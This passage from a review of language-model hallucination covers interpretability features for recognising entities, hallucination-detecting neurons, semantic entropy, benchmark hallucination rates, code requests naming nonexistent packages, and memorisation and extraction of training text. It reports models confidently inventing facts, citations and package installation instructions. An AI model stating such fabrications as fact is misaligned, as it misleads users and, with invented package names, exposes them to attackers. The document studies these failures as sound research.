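The evidence for the misfire comes from one prompt in one model, so it does not show what share of hallucinations arise this way. Lindsey and colleagues had to change the features by large amounts relative to their normal activity to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes. They leave open whether the circuit reflects deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a guess based on the name.

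### The same switch in other models

*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) had already reported similar features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled a subject as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. For every feature, they compared the share of known subjects that activated it with the share of unknown ones. The best features separated known from unknown subjects across all four types. For example, a feature for unknown subjects was active on "Turquoise Submarine", presented as a Beatles song, while the corresponding feature for known subjects was active on "Yellow Submarine".

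Ferrando and colleagues then asked Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model, 100 questions about unknown subjects. Raising the "unknown" feature made the model decline to answer almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Removing that feature's influence from the weights sharply reduced refusals. Raising the "known" feature changed the refusal rate much less, although in one example it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

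The researchers found these features in the pretrained model, and the same features controlled refusals in the chat version. Post-training therefore seems to have connected an existing recognition signal to refusal. The signal also affects recall. When the model answers a factual question, components called attention heads move information from the subject's name to the point where the answer begins. Raising the "unknown" feature made these heads draw less on the name, even for subjects the model knew well. A model steered into declining may therefore also have partly lost access to the fact.

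### Neurons that predict a wrong answer

A model can recognise a name and still get the answer wrong, so other researchers have looked for signs of the error itself. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for these signs in individual neurons, the units that make up part of each layer. They asked six open models each trivia question ten times, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the words containing the answer. They then fitted a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using as few neurons as possible.

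The method needed only about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 3,000 of a model's neurons, depending on the model. On new trivia answers, half of them hallucinated, these "H-Neurons" identified the hallucinations with 70.1% to 83.6% accuracy. Guessing would give 50%, but the same number of randomly chosen neurons gave 56.1% to 68.4%, so other neurons also carry part of the signal. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that does not exist, accuracy was between 72% and 97% for five models but only 43.1%, worse than a coin toss, for Llama 3.1 8B.

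Gao and colleagues also multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from zero to three. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises (for instance, by describing a cat's feathers), adopt misleading statements in the prompt, abandon correct answers when the user objected, and follow harmful instructions. They infer that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result. But the trend was uneven, and they suggest that strong amplification may push a model's internal activity outside its normal range. Some of the changes could therefore come from this disruption rather than from a stronger tendency to comply.

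*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the work on two models with four billion weights, Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma. It reports detection as AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect detection is 1. Detection replicated, though unevenly. For Gemma, the neurons scored 0.811 on trivia, 0.974 on biomedical questions and 0.628 on questions people had typed into Google.

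The claim that hallucination is located in a few particular neurons held up less well, because many neurons carry the signal and the method selected only a sample of them. Of the 22 neurons it selected for Gemma across the three sets of questions, 19 were highly correlated with neurons it did not select. When neurons are highly correlated, a classifier built to use few of them picks one almost arbitrarily. Refitting the classifier on resampled data produced noticeably different selections. A classifier that spreads its weight across correlated neurons ranked at most a quarter of the originally selected neurons among its top ones.

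Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%, so only about one point of the fall was specific to the H-Neurons. The marking scheme counted refusals as wrong, so the score would not have reflected any change from false answers to "I don't know". Cavus and colleagues did not test whether the model's general abilities had suffered. Gao and colleagues had already concluded that simply suppressing the neurons is not enough to control hallucination.

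### Comparing a model's answers with one another

Outsiders cannot see the activations of many commercial models, but they can ask the same question ten times and compare the answers. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues presented as a hallucination detector in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) explains that a wide spread of answers suggests the model lacks the knowledge, and that the spread should be measured over meanings rather than words.

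Software first sorts the answers into groups. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a separate language model usually judges. "14 March" and "March 14" belong together, but "in March" does not imply "14 March" and so gets its own group. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of answers in each group, then, in the form *HalluScan* (2026) gives:

semantic entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

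With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is zero if all ten answers mean the same and 3.32 if all ten differ. Here is how the three questions about the head of government and the schoolteacher might come out:

| Question | Size of each group of answers | Semantic entropy | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government's birthday | 10 | 0 bits | Yes |
| Schoolteacher's birthday | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.85 bits | No |
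| Current head of government | 10, all naming the previous one | 0 bits | No |

For the schoolteacher, the sum is 0.4 × 1.32 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.1 × 3.32. Without grouping, an even split between two ways of writing the same date would raise the first result from 0 to 1 bit.

Because the method measures disagreement, it cannot detect when a model has learned something false or outdated and repeats it every time, as the third question shows. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that agreement among a model's own answers is not independent evidence. Semantic entropy therefore finds only confabulations, hallucinations in which the answer changes arbitrarily from one attempt to the next. It can also raise false alarms, because ten correct replies to "Name a paper by this author" may name ten different papers.

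Generating ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* describes an estimator that needs 41% fewer answers on average for the same performance. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), others have trained classifiers to predict semantic entropy from the model's activations, which takes less compute but requires access to the model's internals.

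### How well detectors hold up

To score a detector, researchers need to know which answers were wrong. Many studies decided this with ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. ROUGE can mark a correct date wrong if the date appears in a long sentence and the reference is only two words, because most of the sentence's words are not in the reference. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE with human judgements on 200 answers, chosen to include many on which ROUGE and a language-model judge disagreed. By the human judgements, only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were wrong, compared with 74% of those that the language model marked wrong.

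The study then re-scored six detectors on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with the language model as judge. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable an answer is under the model that produced it, had the largest fall, with its AUROC dropping from 0.852 to 0.584 on one model and dataset. (The study reports a 45.9% drop because it divides by the lower figure; the drop from the original score is 31%.) Semantic entropy changed less than most, and scored between 0.70 and 0.83. Simple statistics on answer length did about as well as the sophisticated detectors, so some detectors may mainly pick up on length. The new labels are also flawed because the judge counted refusals as hallucinations, which means a detector could score higher by flagging "I don't know".

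These tests used short answers. In longer ones, a false claim can make the model less uncertain about the false claims that follow from it. If a biography begins by giving the schoolteacher the wrong birth year, the model can work out when she started school from that year with little uncertainty. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured this in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. Semantic entropy was 28–34% lower on false claims that directly followed another false claim than on the claim that began the run. There were also nearly four times as many of these later claims as first ones. The uncertainty in the model's next-token probabilities rose at the first false claim and halved within one token, while its disagreement with a larger model took three to five tokens to halve.

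Chakrabarti argues that any detector relying only on a model's own probabilities cannot detect such errors. But the comparison covers only false claims. If true claims later in an answer also have lower entropy, a detector might still tell true claims from false ones, so the figures do not show how much accuracy detectors lose.

*Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) treats hallucination detection as a statistical test and combines several detection scores. Combining scores helps when they fail on different questions. If they all compare the model's answers with one another, none will catch an error that the model repeats every time.

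### Choosing which questions to answer

A detector becomes useful when a system acts on its warning score. In selective answering, the system replies only if the score is below some threshold. Its performance is measured by coverage, the share of questions it answers, and by the error rate among those answers. The table uses invented figures for 1,000 questions, of which the model would get 700 right if it answered them all. These figures correspond to an AUROC of about 0.83, the top of the range for semantic entropy in *The Illusion of Progress*.

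| Threshold | Coverage | Wrong answers given | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 300 | 30% | 0 |
| Moderate | 75% | 120 | 16% | 70 |
| Strict | 40% | 20 | 5% | 320 |

The first cut nearly halves the error rate and loses only a tenth of the right answers. Reducing it to 5% loses nearly half of them. That loss might be acceptable in a system for pension records, but not in a quiz app.

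Existing assistants already answer some questions and abstain on others. In the SimpleQA results of Kalai and colleagues, 57% of GPT-5-mini's answers were wrong, excluding abstentions, compared with 79% for o4-mini, which seldom abstained. If the two models have similar knowledge, GPT-5-mini was evidently better than chance at selecting which questions to answer, but its selection was still poor enough that most of its answers were wrong.

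Conformal methods set the threshold to guarantee a limit on the chance of a wrong answer. For a limit of 5%, a developer might collect 999 questions with known answers and choose the most permissive threshold at which the system gives no more than 49 wrong answers. Even if the system then gets a new question from the same source wrong, there are at most 50 wrong answers among the 1,000 questions. The new question is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, so the chance of a wrong answer to it is at most 5%. The guarantee holds for any model and any detector, but if the detector is useless, the system meets it by answering almost no questions.

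The guarantee's 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only 200 of 1,000 questions and gets 50 wrong, it meets the guarantee, but 25% of the answers it gives are wrong.

A related method, conformal factuality, splits a long answer into separate claims and removes the doubtful ones until the rest meet a chosen standard. Huang notes that the result can be valid but uninformative. For example, a paragraph about the schoolteacher's life may be reduced to "She was a teacher."

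The 5% is also an average. Suppose 900 of 1,000 questions concern famous people, and the system gives a wrong answer to 1% of them. The other 100 concern obscure people, and it gives a wrong answer to 41%. The total is 9 plus 41 wrong answers, or 5%. If a family-history service adopts the same system and 90% of its questions are about obscure people, wrong answers rise to 37%. The model and the threshold are unchanged, but the guarantee no longer holds because the new questions don't come from the same source as the 999.

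An election makes the detector fail in a different way. The questions stay the same, but the recorded answer to one of them is now false, and the detector's score does not reflect the change.

Detectors can also stop working on unfamiliar material. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-Neuron detectors in six fields, including law, finance and computer code, on five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the field where a detector was trained and 0.563 in the others, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But their tasks included judging the mood of financial news and the morality of actions, where a wrong answer need not involve a missing fact. Cavus and colleagues found better transfer between sets of factual questions, with AUROCs from 0.626 to 0.868.

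A detector may still rank answers well in a new setting but need a different cut-off. In the re-test by Cavus and colleagues, a detector trained on the Google questions ranked biomedical answers well, with an AUROC of 0.809. At its original cut-off, however, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on right and on wrong answers) was 54%, where guessing gives 50%. A developer can correct the cut-off with fresh labelled questions from the new setting, provided that someone can establish the right answers.

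### Why the signal does not always reach the answer

A model can make an error even when its activations contain signs of it. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma assistant that, measured just before the answer began, separated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.732 on questions the assistant answered rather than declined. The same feature is active in ordinary text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* cites similar findings from other groups, including one that models invented answers to unanswerable questions even though their activations indicated that the questions had no answer.

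One reason is that researchers train a detector on thousands of answers already marked right or wrong, whereas the model declines to answer only to the extent that post-training has linked its internal signals to declining. Developers have little reason to strengthen that link while the main tests give no credit for abstaining. The link is also weak when someone asks the model what it knows. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a given film or player, it leaned towards "yes" even for ones it knew nothing about.

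Whether Claude 3.5 Haiku apologises or answers is settled at the start of the reply, when the model has recognised a name but has not yet produced the requested title or date. Once it has begun to answer, each further word only has to fit the words before it.

For short factual questions, the small and medium-sized models in these studies hold enough information to usefully rank their answers by how likely they are to be correct, but not enough to guarantee that any one answer is correct. The signal is clearest for subjects absent from a model's training data and less reliable for those it has partly learned. When a model names a former head of government as the current one, there may be no signal of the error, because the name was correct in nearly every document the model was trained on. A model could still learn that officeholders change, and give the date its information ends.

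## How often models state falsehoods from memory

The same set of answers can yield a "hallucination rate" of 10% or 50%, depending on what the tester counts. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 factual questions, which it has to answer from its weights alone. The model gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 20. Each of its 80 answers is a paragraph of five claims, one of which answers the question. Besides the 20 wrong answers, the paragraphs contain 20 other false claims. Twelve paragraphs with a correct main answer contain one each, and the remaining eight are in paragraphs with a wrong main answer.

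| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | 40 false claims out of 400 | 10% |
| Per question | 20 wrong answers out of 100 questions | 20% |
| Per response | 32 responses with at least one false claim, out of 100 | 32% |
| Per question not answered correctly | 20 wrong answers out of 40 | 50% |

The share of responses that contain a false claim depends heavily on their length. If each claim has a 2% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with five claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and one with fifty has a 64% chance. The share of wrong answers among questions not answered correctly measures how often the model guesses when it lacks the answer. For a model that gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong and abstains on 20, this share is 50%. If the model learned half of the answers it is missing, it might get 80 right and 10 wrong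 and abstain on 10. It would then give half as many wrong answers, but the share would still be 50%.

None of these rates shows whether the model had the right answer available. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, the October 2026 paper discussed earlier, proposes testing this by rewording the question without adding hints. If some rewording produces the right answer, the error is called a semantic illusion. If the model is wrong under every wording and never expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation. If it is never right but expresses doubt at least once, the result is classed as uncertainty rather than hallucination. Research on semantic entropy uses "confabulation" differently, for answers that change arbitrarily. A model that always names the former head of government when asked for the current one, without expressing doubt, is confabulating in the new sense but not in the older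 one.

About ten rewordings were enough to give stable labels. When the researchers re-tested 14 existing methods on two models, the methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. The detectors flagged expressed uncertainty more often than hallucinations, so some of their apparent success may come from replies that already warn the reader. The researchers also surveyed 24 authors of hallucination papers. All but one said researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had.

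A drawback of the proposed labels is that they apply to questions rather than replies. If a model confidently gives a wrong date in reply to the user's wording but admits doubt under one of the other wordings, the question is labelled as uncertainty, even though the user saw only the confident falsehood.

### AA-Omniscience and its hallucination rate

The most prominent current test of recall reports the rate per question not answered correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025. Artificial Analysis (2025) shared Kalai and colleagues' objection to grading that rewards guessing. The questions cover business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences, and the humanities and social sciences. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for the current version, defines the rate as:

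hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

If a model gets 550 of 1,000 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 59%, it gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 450. That is about 266 wrong answers, or 27% of all questions. About two thirds of the answers it gives are right, so the 59% does not mean that most of its answers are false.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Both figures are for "max" effort, the setting at which a model reasons most before it answers. GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest share of correct answers, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and above the 58% of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. It therefore answered at most 42% of questions wrongly or not at all. Wrong answers were 59% of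 those, or at most about 25% of all questions.

The table gives results for four other models on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Where it gives only two of the figures, the others are approximate values calculated from those two.

| Model and effort | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer |
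|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 57% | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% | 65% | 17% | 17% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% | 58% | 5% | 37% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. The two Gemini models give very few wrong answers, but Argon leaves about half the questions without a full answer. The hallucination rate also does not measure how many facts a model can recall. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

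The best choice of model depends on how serious an error is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, and Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, followed by Carbon with 54, Opus 5.5 with 48 and Argon with 46. If the models gave the same answers under a penalty of 3, which corresponds to a confidence target of 75%, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would be almost level, at 42 to 44 points. Under a penalty of 9, for a target of 90%, Argon would score about 29 and Carbon 16, while Fable 5.2 would score about −29. A quiz app would do best with Fable 5.2. The pension office, if it had to rely on recall, would do better with Argon and a clerk to look up the half of the questions that Argon leaves unanswered.

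### Why the figures for one model differ

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a much lower rate for Carbon than the 11% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Both figures come from version 1.1, but the 11% is for high effort and Voss does not mention an effort level. Artificial Analysis lists Carbon at 4% for medium effort, so the two reports probably describe the same model at different settings. Voss writes that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, but the rate leaves out the questions that Carbon answered correctly, so the share of all questions would be lower.

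Results also change between versions of the test, so comparisons between models are safer within one version. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave Argon's rate as 15% at high effort, with 50% of answers right. A month later, on version 1.1, its rate at the same effort was 4%. For that version, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or had mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's rate fell only from 51% to 50%, so it is unclear why Argon's fell so far.

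Developers' own figures can differ even more. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, early versions of its announcement gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which matches Carbon's figure only by coincidence. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page and found that OpenAI had lowered the figure to 2% within hours, and the figure for the older GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Both figures for GPT-6 Astra are far below its rate of about 50% on AA-Omniscience, so if one company reports 2% and another 50%, the gap could easily come from the tests they used rather than from their models.

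### Requests for things that do not exist

Unlike the questions in AA-Omniscience, which have answers, the requests in *Refusing the Impossible* were for computer code that nobody could properly write. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 of them in six programming languages. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, such as counting the distinct items in an endless stream with a fixed amount of memory. Others named a software package, algorithm or language feature that does not exist. A few contained traps such as a misspelled package name, where the right response was to correct the spelling.

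One test for distinguishing hallucinated code from ordinary bugs is whether a perfect debugger could fix the program without changing what it relies on. A sorting routine that stops one item too early has an ordinary bug, but a program that loads a non-existent package contains hallucinated code, because it cannot work until someone replaces the package.

The researchers tested 17 open-weight models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. The models hallucinated on 54% of the requests, refused 31%, and responded correctly to most of the rest. Hallucination rates ranged from 23% for the best model to 90% for the worst. The researchers also wrote 91 matching requests that could be met, for example by replacing an invented package with a real one that does the same job. The models wrongly refused only once in 1,547 replies to these requests, so they could have refused far more often before caution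 became a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the replies and agreed with human labels on 130 of the 138 that the researchers checked.

One request was about "dotenv-vault-lite", an invented JavaScript package for loading settings from a file. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model in the study, gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip, and 15 other models also treated the package as real. Such answers are a security risk because an attacker can publish a package under the invented name.

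The benefit of size depended on the kind of request.

| Kind of request | Hallucination rate, models up to 7 billion weights | Hallucination rate, models of 80 billion or more |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretically impossible tasks | 84% | 32% |
| Plausible things that do not exist | 88% | 61% |

Kalai and Vempala's distinction between facts that follow from rules and arbitrary facts may explain the difference. A larger model can learn the theorem that rules out an impossible algorithm and apply it to a new case. No rule determines whether a package called "express-fastrouter" exists, and hardly any document would mention that it doesn't. DeepSeek-V3.2 hallucinated on all 22 requests for invented JavaScript and Rust packages. A program that checks names against the official registry would catch all of these invented packages.

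The wording of a request affected results more than the choice of model. The request explained 34% of the variation in results, while the model explained 15%. Models caught misspelled names 86% of the time, but they wrote code for plausibly spelled fictional names 94% of the time. Presenting a task as routine work rather than as a question raised the hallucination rate by 21 percentage points, which is a problem for professional use because most requests there are routine work.

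Nearly every request was designed to trick the models, so the 54% is not an error rate for everyday programming. It also includes replies that warned a package might not exist but used it anyway. Dasu and colleagues classed 66% of the hallucinations as confident fabrications with no caveat, which is about 36% of all replies to the 270 requests. All the models were open-weight, so the results do not show how the leading commercial models would have done.

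### Weaknesses that have faded

Many well-known weaknesses of language models are no longer typical of new models. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to the results for each finding and estimated how much of the original effect remained at the end of that period. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

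By this measure, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had become stronger. *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский), a Russian press account of the study, reports that the findings that faded took about 16 months on average to disappear after publication. About 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication.

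Early findings on how often models invent references are now out of date. In 2023, William Walters and Esther Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented citations, although some models still did. The decline fits Kalai and Vempala's view that such errors were never statistically necessary. Lawyers and students may still receive false citations, because people still use older and smaller models.

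Invented package names and errors in specialised subjects had become less common but had not disappeared. Both involve names and details that appear in few documents or none, so more training on ordinary text helps less. The result for package names agrees with the 61% that Dasu and colleagues found for invented things in their largest models.

Published error rates often lag behind these changes. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the typical model was 15.6 months old when the results appeared online. In 2026, 69% of the publications covered models at least a year old. An error rate from such a publication may be accurate for the model tested but a poor guide to the one a reader is using.

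### Why some rates remain high

Models can overcome some weaknesses and still have hallucination rates above 50%, partly because test designers keep replacing the questions that models have learned to answer. Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on version 1.1 because it removed the easy questions, not because the models got worse. A fixed test such as the 2023 literature reviews can show a problem disappearing, while an updated test shows how models handle the questions that are still difficult.

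Measuring wrong answers as a share of the questions a model doesn't get right also hides progress. A model that gets half the questions right and guesses wrongly on 57% of the rest, instead of declining to answer, gives wrong answers to about 28% of all questions. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same 57% rate but gets 79% of questions right, so it gives wrong answers to only 12% of all questions.

Newer models give more right answers or have lower hallucination rates, but seldom both. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that when AA-Omniscience first appeared, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net score was 13. Later, when GPT-5.5 led the test with 57% of answers right, Artificial Analysis listed a version of Grok 4.20 as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 17%. On the revised test, Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most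 answers right, at 79%, and the Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Developers can evidently train a capable model to abstain, so the high hallucination rates of the other leading models are at least partly their developers' choice.

Increasing model size alone has had mixed effects. It helped much more with impossible tasks than with invented packages, and OpenAI's gpt-oss models with 20 billion and 120 billion weights had the same overall hallucination rate in the code study.

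Longer reasoning helps much more when a model can work out the answer than when it has to remember it. Raising Claude Fable 5.2 from high to max effort increased its right answers on AA-Omniscience only from 77% to 79%, and its wrong answers stayed at 12–13% of all questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from medium to high effort increased its hallucination rate from 4% to 11%. Longer reasoning may lead a model to give a plausible answer it would otherwise have withheld, but the published figures do not establish the cause.

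A model can also reason for so long that it never answers. MiniMax-M3, which hallucinated least in the code study, used its entire output allowance on reasoning for 28 of 361 requests, and five of those remained unanswered even with an allowance of 131,072 tokens. Dasu and colleagues count an empty reply to an impossible request as a hallucination, although it contains no false statement.

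## How models store training text and how much they can reproduce

Repetition in the training data is the best-known reason why a model stores one text and not another. For example, a model may be able to recite most of a famous novel but not give a schoolteacher's birthday from an obituary. Training handles both texts in the same way, but passages from the novel may have appeared many times, while the obituary appeared once. The size of the model and the amount of other training text also matter.

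### How a model memorises a passage

Each time a model sees a passage in pretraining, it assigns slightly higher probabilities to the passage's tokens, which lowers the passage's loss (the average prediction penalty per token). Small gains per token can greatly raise the probability of generating the whole passage, because that probability is the product of the token probabilities.

| Probability of each correct token | Loss per token | Chance of sampling 50 tokens exactly |
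|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | About 1 in a quadrillion |
| 80% | 0.32 bits | About 1 in 70,000 |
| 90% | 0.15 bits | About 1 in 200 |
| 99% | 0.01 bits | About 60% |

A passage can therefore go from practically unobtainable to easily obtained while its loss falls by less than one bit per token.

Training on other text can undo this progress. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published the training data and copies of each model saved throughout training. For each model, they took 64 passages that the finished model could recite and 64 that it could not. Half of each group had appeared more than five times in the training data, and the other half five times or fewer.

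For each saved copy, the researchers simulated a training update and calculated how well its direction matched the one that would lower a passage's loss. A score of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no effect, and a negative score means the update raises the loss. In the 1-billion-weight model, updates from the passage itself scored 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent passages the model memorised, about 0.25 for rare ones it memorised, and about 0.18 for passages it did not memorise.

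Updates from other training text had negative scores for the memorised passages that appeared often, so the model kept partly forgetting them and needed more repetitions to restore them. For the memorised passages that appeared rarely, the effect of other text averaged close to zero. This may explain why a model can retain some passages after only a few appearances, although each group contained only 32 passages.

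The loss on memorised passages diverged from the loss on other passages within the first 1,000 steps, less than 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised passages, but it still made mistakes when reproducing many of them. Tests that require exact reproduction therefore detect memorisation late.

### What makes memorisation more likely

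Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, established the three best-known factors that affect how much training text a model reproduces. Models reproduced more if they were larger, if the text had more copies in the training data, and if the prompt included more of the preceding text. Each relationship was log-linear, so going from 10 to 100 copies increases reproduction about as much as going from 100 to 1,000. The pattern was less consistent across model families.

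The effect of repetition is hard to isolate in ordinary training data, because a sentence that appears often may also be simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) therefore inserted texts such as book passages and invented biographies into the training data, choosing at random whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens. Memorisation depended on how frequent a text was relative to the whole collection. When a password appeared only once, a model trained on 100 billion tokens memorised it better than one trained on 500 billion.

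Wei and colleagues also trained six models with the texts inserted at different stages. Models could forget texts that appeared only early in training, which fits the overwriting that Eichin and colleagues observed. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers dilute sensitive text with more data and place it early in training.

*Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) also reports that a smaller model, with 1 billion weights, memorised less text word for word than one with 3 billion trained under the same conditions. The models recalled the openings of repeated excerpts much better than stretches chosen at random, so measured memorisation depends on which part of a text the tester checks.

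Unlike the other two factors, prompt length changes only what a test reveals, not what the weights contain. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports that about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* could be extracted from Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts. But for another book, long sections could not be extracted at any prompt length tested.

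### How much a model can store

Morris and colleagues measure memorisation in bits to estimate a model's total capacity. If a model gives a text probability p, a compression program using the model can encode the text in about −log₂ p bits. They compare the trained model with a reference model, which represents what one could predict from general patterns alone. Any bits the trained model saves beyond the reference model count as unintended memorisation, while what the reference model can also predict counts as generalisation.

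Suppose the reference model gives the schoolteacher's true birthday a probability of 1 in 365, so the date takes about 8.5 bits to encode. If the trained model gives it a probability of one half, the date takes 1 bit, and the trained model has memorised about 7.5 bits. But if both models can work out 2 to the power of 100, the trained model needs about as many bits as the reference model to encode the answer. Its correct answer therefore counts as generalisation, even if that calculation was in its training data.

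Morris and colleagues then trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens. They drew each token from 2,048 equally likely options, so each sequence contained 704 bits. Random sequences have no patterns, so anything a model learns about them is memorisation. As the researchers added more sequences, the amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off. For a model with 6.86 million parameters (weights), it levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, they estimated that models can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so the models did not use most of the extra bits to store data.

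At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens. Spread evenly, the capacity would be about one bit for every 520 tokens, so the model cannot store most of its training text.

The model's capacity need not be spread evenly over its training text, so it could store particular books in full even though its average capacity per token of that text is tiny. Suppose a novel has 100,000 tokens, and storing it exactly takes 3 bits per token beyond what general patterns predict. The total is 300,000 bits, about one hundred-thousandth of the model's capacity. The model could in principle hold 96,000 such novels if it stored nothing else, and they would make up less than 0.1% of its training text.

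These figures extrapolate from random-sequence experiments on models with at most 20 million parameters, and other researchers have found different constants. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured about 0.785 bits per parameter in small two-layer models. Those models had to memorise one random label for each four-token input, whereas the models of Morris and colleagues had to memorise whole sequences. Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits from a different method. Such constants can depend on the network's design, the data, the length of training and what the researchers count as stored. Training may also miss the most efficient way to store the data, so a measured figure is a lower bound on what the network could hold. At 0.785 bits per parameter, the 8-billion-parameter model would hold about 0.8 gigabytes, and even less of its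 training text would fit.

With ordinary text, the models memorised individual examples until their capacity was full. Given more data, they stored less about each example and relied more on general patterns. When the training set was large enough and contained no duplicates, they completed training passages barely more often than unseen ones. Morris and colleagues conclude that the successful completions in that setting came from generalisation.

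### Testing what a model can reproduce

The standard extraction test takes 100 consecutive tokens from the training data and gives the model the first 50 (about 37 words). The software then picks the most probable token at every step, and the test succeeds only if the result matches the next 50 tokens exactly.

In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) show why the length of the completion matters. They tested OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after it ended. When the model had to complete only 10 tokens, it reproduced 7.5% of the training passages but also about 1.8% of the later ones, so roughly a quarter of its apparent recall could be good guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and about 0.04%, and the later passage behind the second figure turned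 out to contain text from the training data.

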